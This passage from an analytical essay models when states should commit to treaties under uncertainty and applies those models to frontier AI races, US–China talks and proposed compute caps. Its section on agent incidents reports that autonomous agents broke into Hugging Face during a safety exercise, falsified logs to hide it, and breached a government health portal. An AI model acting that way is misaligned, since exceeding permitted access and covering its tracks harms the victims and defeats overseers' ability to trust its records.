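A trigger by itself does not keep the eleven together, however, because no single member is pivotal once the news is bad, as under Partial Learning. The treaty needs something else to make each member pivotal, such as a minimum-participation rule, under which it takes effect only once a certain number of states have ratified it. The table compares the results for risk-neutral states:

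| Terms of the treaty | Members | Expected total per period |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint whatever the evidence, no exit | 11 | −8.1 |
| Members decide after seeing the evidence | 8 | −11.8 |
| Restraint only if harm is high, minimum of 11 members | 11 | −9.4 |
| Restraint only if harm is high, minimum of 20 members | 20 | −2.3 |
| No treaty until the evidence arrives | 17 or 8 | −9.8, after a period at −18.1 |

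Risk-averse states often did better to wait because caution shrank the early treaty. A minimum of eleven would prevent that too.

These results depend on whether states believe the rule will be kept. If ten sign and the eleventh refuses, the ten could drop the rule and write a new treaty among themselves. If the harm proved high, each of the ten would gain 0.289 from this, and the eleventh state knows it. The rule is believable only if replacing the treaty is slow or costly, or if the others would rather wait for the missing state, as they would in some of Kováč and Schmidt's examples.

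A minimum participation requirement can also give one state too much power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, several months after the European Union accepted Russia's terms for joining the World Trade Organization.

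Triggers have a different weakness: states may dispute whether the evidence has met the condition, and the default obligation continues while they do. If a treaty starts without limits and adds them when evidence of danger emerges, members that want to avoid limits benefit from prolonging the dispute. If it starts with limits, those members must produce convincing evidence of safety to have them relaxed. Starting with limits is safer when the harm would be irreversible, but states must accept stricter obligations when they join.

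### What a signature reveals

Governments may wait because they hope to learn from one another. *Informational Benefits of International Environmental Agreements* (Glazer and Proost, 2008) models two governments that each have their own imperfect evidence about whether environmental action is worthwhile.

Suppose serious and mild danger are equally likely at first, and each of two governments has evidence that is right 75 percent of the time. A government whose evidence points to serious danger is then 75 percent sure of it. If it knew the other government's evidence agreed, it would be 90 percent sure. If both need to be 80 percent sure before they act, each waits for the other to go first, so neither acts even when both have evidence of serious danger.

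A minimum-participation rule solves this problem. If the treaty takes effect only when both governments ratify, each can sign based on its own evidence, because its signature binds it only if the other has seen the same signs. The rule works here even if neither country benefits from the other's restraint. Its purpose here is to combine what the governments know, whereas in the twenty-state example it prevented free riding.

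How much other governments learn from a signature depends on who signs. In Glazer and Proost's model, joining reveals nothing if a government favours environmental action whatever the evidence, but it can be very persuasive if the government usually resists such action. The small island states that ratified Kyoto in 1998 had good reason to join on almost any estimate of the danger, so other governments probably learned little about the size of the danger from these early ratifications.

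Early joiners may also mislead other states. A state that benefits from restraint by others may sign even when it has evidence that the risk is low, in order to persuade them to follow. Once the others realize that it would sign in any case, they stop treating its signature as evidence that the risk is high.

A region can also use delay to signal that it benefits little from acting. *Signaling in International Environmental Agreements* (Jakob and Lessmann, 2011) models one region paying another to provide a benefit they share, such as lower emissions. Suppose action costs the second region 10 and brings it a benefit of either 8 or 4, and only that region knows which. It needs a payment of at least 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, so it has a reason to understate its benefit. A region that benefits a lot loses more by waiting, so a long enough delay can convince the paying region that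 the benefit is small. Likewise, a paying region can act early to prove that it values cooperation highly. Because these signals are costly, both regions end up worse off than if each had known the other's benefits from the start.

Jakob and Lessmann also describe a 2004 model by Brandt in which countries are unsure how much it costs to cut emissions, but expect their costs to be similar. A country that privately learns that cuts are cheap can make some early to show the others, which gives them the information they were waiting for.

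### Learning the same thing together

A joint scientific body could give governments much of this information directly. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) cites the political scientist Robert Keohane's argument that international institutions help states partly by improving the flow of information and reducing uncertainty. In the example with two governments, a body that combined their evidence would make both 90 percent sure at once. Neither would then have to interpret the other's signature or risk being misled by it.

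Scientific agreement may not be enough, however. Glazer and Proost point out that governments can share the IPCC's view of how the climate works and still disagree about the cost of climate change, the cost of policies against it and who should pay. A body that studies only the physical danger does not settle these disagreements, so governments still have reasons to wait.

Its findings can also make agreement harder if they arrive before states have joined. Since the late 1970s, a joint European programme has measured how sulphur pollution crosses borders. Its data gave governments a common basis for negotiation, but also showed which countries mainly received pollution and which mainly sent it. Norway and Sweden, which received far more than they sent, joined the 1985 protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent, but Britain, one of the largest exporters, did not.

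## Do the treaty models fit frontier AI?

Economists designed the treaty models for pollution that many similar states produce. Frontier AI differs from it in several ways that affect the timing of an agreement:

| | Treaty model | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Seven or more | Perhaps only two that matter at first |
| Value of restraint | Worthwhile for the world whether the harm is high or low | In dispute |
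| States outside the agreement | Save the cost of restraint | May also gain lasting power over the members |
| Learning about the harm | Free, perfect and public | Slow and often secret, and may require building the systems in question |

### How many states does the result need?

Ulph and colleagues found that risk-averse states usually do better to wait, but their assumptions exclude small groups of states. They assumed that the size of the treaty would change noticeably once states learned the harm. Let nₕ be the number of members if γ is high, nₗ the number if it is low, and nₘ the number if it is halfway between. Their condition is

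2 ≤ nₕ < nₘ − 1 < nₘ + 1 < nₗ ≤ N

These are all whole numbers. Since nₕ is at least 2, nₘ − 1 is at least 3, so nₘ is at least 4. Then nₘ + 1 is at least 5, so nₗ is at least 6, and there must be at least six states.

Even six states are too few, because all three sizes depend on γ. If two states join when the harm is high, γₕ is at least 1/2. If at least four join at the midpoint of γₕ and γₗ, that midpoint is below 1/3. γₗ must then be below 1/6, so at least seven states join when the harm is low. Seven states are enough if, for example, γ is either 0.15 or 0.5.

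Learning can still affect smaller groups. Among three states, all three would join at γ = 0.4 but only two at γ = 0.6. With two states, however, learning changes nothing. A treaty between them can help only if γ is between 1/2 and 1, and 1/γ then always rounds up to 2. If either state left, the other would stop restraining itself too, so the leaver would gain 1 and lose 2γ, which is more than 1. Both therefore join and restrain themselves fully, whatever γ is within that range and however risk averse they are.

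Two such states gain nothing by waiting, and each loses 2γ − 1 for every period without a treaty, or 0.4 if γ is 0.7. Risk aversion did matter in Endres and Ohl's model, but the two states in that model chose their actions separately, without a treaty.

A treaty model with two countries may fit frontier AI. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the race as a contest between two superpowers because computing power and talent are so concentrated. They expect that more states may become able to compete later. Those states could then take advantage of a treaty between the United States and China without joining it, and the problems of larger groups would return.

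### What if restraint turns out to be a mistake?

In the treaty model, a world government would stop the harmful activity at either value of γ. People disagree about whether the same is true of AI. If advanced AI is easy to control, slowing its development delays medical and economic benefits for little gain in safety.

We can add this possibility to the two-state case by letting γ be either 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability. At 0.3, the two states together gain 0.8 per period by carrying on, so they don't need a treaty. At 0.9, they lose 1.6 by carrying on and should stop. If they learn γ after one period, their expected totals are:

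| | While γ is unknown | In each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a permanent treaty now | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the facts | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sign now and decide again later | 0 | 0.4 |

Learning is now valuable, and waiting is better than a permanent treaty if the states value each period more than half as much as the one before. But signing now and deciding again later is better than either, as it was in the twenty-state example at ρ = 5. Neither state can free ride after the news arrives, because if one left the treaty and carried on, the other would too.

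Risk aversion also works differently here. Suppose low harm has an 80 percent chance. Carrying on then gains each state an average of 0.16 per period over stopping, so risk-neutral states would carry on. If π₀ follows Ulph and colleagues' rule, it is 0.99, and a state that carries on ends up with either 1.39 or 0.19. A state with ρ = 2 values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 0.61, so it prefers the 0.99 that both get if they stop. More risk-averse states are therefore more willing to sign before they know how severe the harm is. Risk aversion shrank the early treaty in larger groups, but it can't do so here because both states are always pivotal.

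### Falling behind

In the two-state treaty model, a state outside the treaty still benefits by avoiding the burden of restraint. But a state that develops advanced AI first might also gain military or economic power that it could use against the state that held back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes this advantage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which stands for catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, where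 x is less than one half.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. The payoffs to a country are then:

| The country and its rival | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival does not | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates, it does not | 3.4 | 1.4 |

At c = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate. At c = 3 it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does, but not alone. The game changes when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 in this example.

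In both columns, a country that holds back alone is worse off than if both had accelerated, so a treaty in this race without the main rival would leave its members worse off than no treaty. In the pollution model, members of a stable treaty are better off than with no treaty even though some states stay out, so a small group of cautious states can usefully start one.

Abraham and colleagues don't compare different times of learning, but their payoffs show that learning c before acting can help or hurt. Suppose c is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the countries don't know which, mutual restraint is stable because the average is 2, and each gets 6. If they find out first, they still get 6 when c is 3, provided they coordinate, but they race and get 5 when c is 1, for an average of 5.5. Learning first helps if c is instead equally likely to be 1 or 1.8. The average of 1.4 is too low to stop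 the race, so each country expects 4.6 without learning, compared with 5.5 if they learn first.

Governments that already think the danger is serious enough to prefer mutual restraint should therefore commit before they learn more, if they can make the commitment last. Other governments may need evidence of greater danger before they can agree. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way, and they stress that cooperation would also require ways to verify what each side is doing.

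*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic about the incentives. It argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. For example, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race could lead to war between great powers. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it could rely on the other to show restraint too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that including risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, in the analysis could create conditions for cooperation.

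### Four outcomes of a race

Roussel and colleagues give each of two states a choice between racing and pausing. A state that races develops superintelligence faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. If a state that paused wins, there is no risk. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0 when there is no catastrophe.

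In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends only on what the winner of the race did, so a state can reduce it by pausing alone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the full harm if either one accelerates. Because of this difference, only Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival is racing.

Their formulas give the following results if the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. In the last column, one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

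| Cost of catastrophe, C | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcome regions Preemption (both race), Trust (either both race or both pause), Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). In the Trust region, an agreement only has to assure each state that the other will pause. In the Subversion region, a promise to pause is not enough, because the laggard sees racing as its only real chance to win. A smaller prize for the winner would make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

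Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes pausing more attractive. With little uncertainty, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Doubling the model's uncertainty parameter lowers this to 68 percent, so the state gets less in return for the added danger. Between equals, a mutual pause is then possible once C exceeds about 0.8 instead of 1.6, and each state should pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds 2.2 instead of 8.9.

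In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the two states always wins, so this parameter measures how unpredictable the winner is. That unpredictability resembles the veil of uncertainty and gives the states a reason to agree before one becomes confident of victory. Roussel and colleagues describe the parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but to represent that, the model would need another outcome in which nobody builds it.

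The model also assumes that a pause makes the winner's system completely safe. If researchers could not solve the safety problem during the pause, states would gain less from it. States in the model also choose only once, so they cannot pause, see what they learn and then reconsider.

In this model, a more cautious government would put a higher value on C, which favors restraint. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new public safety institutes. None of these shows how a government would weigh catastrophe against losing the race.

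### When a larger danger does not slow the race

States may no longer respond to better evidence by the time it arrives. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals already in a race may ignore even an enormous danger if they expect to suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out Tan's payoffs in a compact form. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner keeps the whole prize, the payoffs are

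Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when πV is greater than I. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect this choice. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, a state will deploy once the prize is worth 20. But deployment isn't worth its risks, even to the winner, unless the prize is worth at least 120. If D were 1,000, a state would still deploy at 20, although the prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify the risks.

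Tan expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race for the same reason. A government that waits for such a warning before negotiating might then find that the warning changes nothing.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy just as soon and just as unsafely. If restraint by one state lowered the risk, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan explains the contrast with Abraham and colleagues by saying that they describe countries that can still choose whether to start racing, while the rivals in his model have already started. If he is right, negotiations should begin before each side treats the other's acceleration as certain.

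Sharing the prize would also help, much as transfers did in the climate model. In the example, if the follower received about 45 percent of the prize, the leader would no longer deploy before the prize justified the risk.

### What rivals learn about each other

The treaty models deal with information about the size of the harm. States in a race also learn about one another's progress, and that can make them less careful.

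*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) studied this using a model from which much later work on AI races developed. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

Suppose two teams each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 2, and each considers defeat as bad as disaster. The formulas give these risks:

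| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its capability chooses full safety, because it has an even chance of winning and no reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. A team ahead by 0.3 provides only 0.3 of full safety, because otherwise its rival could gain by overtaking it.

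*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. When information about capabilities is public, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and those that learn they are close take more risks. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it is safer, though states are never worse off when none of them knows any state's capability, including its own.

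Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's progress, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles rapidly. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

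For AI, information about danger and information about capability may be hard to separate. A test that shows whether a system can help attack computer networks also shows how advanced its developer is. A joint scientific body could settle disputes about the danger, as in the earlier treaty examples, but it could also show two close rivals how small the gap between them is. Whether knowing this would make them more careful depends on how decisive they expect a small lead to be.

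### Learning by building

Research that puts nobody at risk can reveal some facts about a new technology, but others appear only when someone builds it. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He urged the US government to delay the atomic bomb so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first explosion.

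In the treaty models, states learn the true γ whether or not they continue the harmful activity. With AI, states may learn less if they all stop, and if they continue, they may find out how dangerous a system is only after building it. Waiting for the facts can therefore mean running the risk in order to measure it, which is a form of endogenous risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states use a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. So not every race forces both sides to deploy as early as they can.

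Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In their model, two rival firms can choose at any time how fast to advance, from zero to full speed, while the safety limit rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's capabilities stay within that limit. Beyond it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

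Firms do better by advancing only as fast as safety does if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g) times the yearly growth in profits from racing. If racing at full speed would raise each firm's profits by 10 percent a year and g is one half, that threshold is about 5 percent a year. Firms may still race above the threshold, because racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of risk and each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other, so only a high risk rules out permanent racing.

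Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In their model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a pause always closes the gap eventually. If g is one quarter, the firms need a three-year pause for every year of racing to get back within the safety limit. But if researchers need the newest systems to study the newest dangers, a pause would also slow safety research and take longer to work. The case for a pause therefore depends partly on how much researchers can still learn from existing systems.

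### Will the answer come in time?

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophic outcome. They report that median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent, while respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. These figures cover different outcomes, so they aren't directly comparable.

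None of them yields the 15 percent used in the race model. In the largest survey, about half of the researchers or fewer gave 10 percent or more, so the typical answer was probably around 10 percent or lower. The risk level chosen affects how high C must be for a mutual pause to be stable. If the states are evenly matched, luck plays little part and the winner takes everything, a pause is stable at a 15 percent risk when C is above about 1.6. C has to be above 2.9 at a 5 percent risk, but only above 0.6 at 30 percent. These figures also depend on the model's assumption that a state can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

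More research may narrow the range, but researchers have no track record of superintelligent systems from which to estimate how often they cause disasters. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for strong evidence may leave societies unprotected.

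Treaties also take time after governments decide to act. The Montreal Protocol entered into force about fifteen months after governments adopted it, and Kyoto took more than seven years. The table shows the chance that AGI would arrive before a treaty took effect, if its chance of arriving were the same every year:

| Chance of AGI in each year | Treaty takes 15 months | Treaty takes 7 years |
|---|---|---|
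| 5% | 6% | 30% |
| 10% | 12% | 52% |
| 20% | 24% | 79% |

These delays begin only after negotiators agree on a text, so any years spent waiting for evidence or negotiating add to them. The assumption of a constant yearly chance may also be wrong. Abraham and colleagues note that the chance may rise as knowledge accumulates, which would make each further year of delay more dangerous than the last.

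The expected arrival date of AGI also affects governments' incentives. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries earn from ordinary AI progress every year until AGI arrives. If they earn more in those years from baseline development than from acceleration, a distant AGI makes cooperation easier. In the example with c = 1, if a country that accelerates alone earns 0.1 less in each such year, mutual restraint is stable when the yearly chance of AGI is below about 14 percent. But if acceleration earns more, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, because countries give up those earnings for longer. Governments that postpone an agreement because they think AGI is far away may therefore find it no easier to reach, even if they are right about the date.

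## Are states waiting on frontier AI, and what do proposed agreements ask of them?

By late 2026, governments had agreed to discuss frontier AI and study it together but had accepted very few obligations. Their stated reasons for not accepting more are more about competition and expected gains than doubt about the danger. Researchers have proposed treaties that states would join before they know how dangerous the technology is. These proposals differ mainly in what states must do while they are uncertain and what happens once there is evidence.

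### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so it was not in force, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article about an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh.

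The treaty would do little to restrain frontier AI even if it were in force. It requires governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cover national defence. Each party must consider banning certain uses but decides for itself whether to do so. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but so far has mainly let governments express support.

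The United Nations has started by building shared knowledge about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize the evidence on AI every year without telling governments what to do. The same resolution set up a global dialogue on AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A month later, more than 200 prominent people issued a nonbinding call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviors of AI that no state would allow.

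The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and began a new series of talks in September 2026. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired the September meeting, and the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents. They later set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

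Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it is the closest the two governments have come to a red line. But the Chinese account refers more generally to keeping AI under human control, and the US had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the summit.

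| Initiative | What states have done | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Many signed, but only the EU had ratified by September 2026 | Obligations, not yet in force |
| UN scientific panel | Created it by resolution | Shared knowledge |
| UN global dialogue | Agreed to meet | Talks |
| Call for AI red lines | Received a request to set limits | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed to meet and to alert each other | Talks and shared knowledge |
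| US–China understanding on military AI | Leaders agreed on a principle | Political statement |
| White House accord with AI companies | The US government accepted voluntary promises from companies | No obligation between states |

Governments are mostly heading towards what the treaty models call Full Learning, since they are gathering facts before they accept limits. That doesn't show that they are waiting in order to learn more.

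### The reasons governments give

Governments sometimes say they are waiting to understand the danger. In February 2024 the British government said that AI would eventually require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured". This was its reason for not yet planning a domestic law, but the same reasoning would apply to a treaty.

American officials have mostly given other reasons. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Later that year Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United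 States rejected centralized international control of AI. These arguments concern competition, expected gains and sovereignty, and better evidence of danger would not necessarily refute any of them.

Waiting for facts also does not easily explain the delay in ratifying the Council of Europe treaty. A party can leave on about three months' notice, so a government that ratified and then changed its mind would lose little. Portfolio gives more ordinary reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties would also interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, and some governments may not want that to begin soon.

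Competition is the most important obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view that the modest results of the September summit may be nearly as much as the relationship allows.

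If McGuire is right, each government may have a reason to negotiate later. The United States can hope that its controls on chip exports will widen its lead, and China can hope to close the gap. They can't both be right, but while both are optimistic, each expects better terms later. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen says in the same article that Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

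This kind of waiting is more like the bargaining in Beccherle and Tirole's model than the waiting in Ulph and colleagues' model. It would end if the rivals learned enough about their relative strength, which a scientific panel on the dangers of AI would not tell them.

A lead in AI can also make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution believes Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

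Doubt about the danger may still matter more than these statements suggest. A government sure of catastrophe would presumably care less about its lead, so governments may care so much about competition partly because they are unsure how bad the danger is. They may also find it easier to defend a policy at home by citing a rival than by admitting that they are unsure.

### What the agent incidents taught governments

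In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs, apparently to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

These incidents seem to have affected what governments discuss. Before the September summit, Bessent named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks on which the two countries wanted common ground, according to the 星島日報 article *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the new channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that if agents broke into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, it is unclear how either government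 could show that it had not ordered an attack.

None of this shows that a government changed its mind about limiting AI development. Trump expressed reluctance about guardrails after the Hugging Face attack, and his agreement with Xi was to talk and exchange warnings. Even the evidence linking the incidents to that channel is mostly their timing.

How much a government should learn from such an incident depends on how likely the incident was even if advanced AI is not very hard to control. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI will prove very hard to control, and that in that case an incident like this was 90 percent likely by now. If it thinks the incident was 60 percent likely otherwise, say because companies were careless with their tests, its estimate rises only to 27 percent. If it thinks the incident was only 10 percent likely otherwise, its estimate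 rises to 69 percent.

The new estimate may not change policy. In Abraham and colleagues' numerical example of a race, two countries can sustain mutual restraint only if the average cost of catastrophe, c, is above 1.6. Suppose c is 3 if AI is hard to control and 1 if it is not, and the average before the incident is 1.4. If the incident raises the probability that AI is hard to control to 27 percent, the average rises to about 1.5 and the countries still race. If the probability rises to 69 percent, the average rises to 2.4 and they can stop. Two governments could therefore both take an incident seriously and keep racing because neither raised its estimate enough.

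Governments may learn more from a long record of incidents than from a single one. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, argues that without a reporting system, governments will have no record of cases and so cannot work out how the risk develops. It suggests that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report.

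Much about how governments would report AI incidents to each other is still undefined. Triolo notes that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Governments may also be reluctant to send reports because they could reveal how advanced a country's systems are.

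### Restraint first or oversight first

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assesses when states should relax limits on AI. It starts from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), which proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The coalition would track advanced chips to check that states comply.

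Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, states would restrain themselves while still uncertain, as under No Learning, but the cap could later be lifted. Finke reports three of the conditions: experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work, there are strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global AI project exists under international monitoring. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 also sets conditions, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

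The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove danger before restraint begins, and the cap stays if governments disagree about the evidence. But it may stay too long. A state that benefits from the cap could keep asking for more evidence, and a state whose participation in the global project was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to take part. Russia once had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol.

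A cap on computing power also doesn't keep the danger constant, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years a training run at the cap would match one that used 32 times as much at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some kinds of research, though research is harder to monitor than a large data center.

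*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could build systems above a threshold of computing power only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the developers' models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

This is closer to Partial Learning, because states join first and restrain themselves later if the evidence points to danger. They give up less at the start and avoid a pause that may prove unnecessary. They can also learn from systems as developers build them, which may be the only way to discover some dangers.

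Partial Learning usually gave risk-neutral states the worst result in the twenty-state model, but that objection no longer applies if only two states matter, because both are then pivotal. The treaty would depend more on whether auditors could find the danger before a system causes harm, and then persuade governments with a stake in the system to accept the finding.

### A fixed period and then a new decision

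Finke proposes a five-year agreement that sets a cap at the start. Meanwhile, a new international organization would work out the conditions under which states could safely raise the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

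Finke's plan models the new organization on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which governments first agreed to do research. But AI advances much faster than ozone loss did, so under the plan states accept limits first and postpone only the decision about how to relax them. This resembles No Learning for five years, followed by a new decision based on what the states have learned by then.

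Finke surveyed earlier treaties for rules about when states should stop restraining themselves. None of them specifies that it ends once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before then:

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years, after which the whole treaty ended | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
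| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many states do not recognize it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | No state has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with possible extensions | 6 months | Other agreements followed, the last of which has expired |
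| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | No state has left |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

The ABM Treaty may be the most useful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, including some that neither had yet developed, so each gave up a possible advantage over the other. The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew, arguing that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. An agreement between two leading AI powers could fail in the same way if one of them began to worry more about an outsider than about the other.

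Finke's four-month notice period is meant for a case where a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a system at the cap and starts to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a member that gives notice when construction starts would be free to respond by the time the outsider is ready. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

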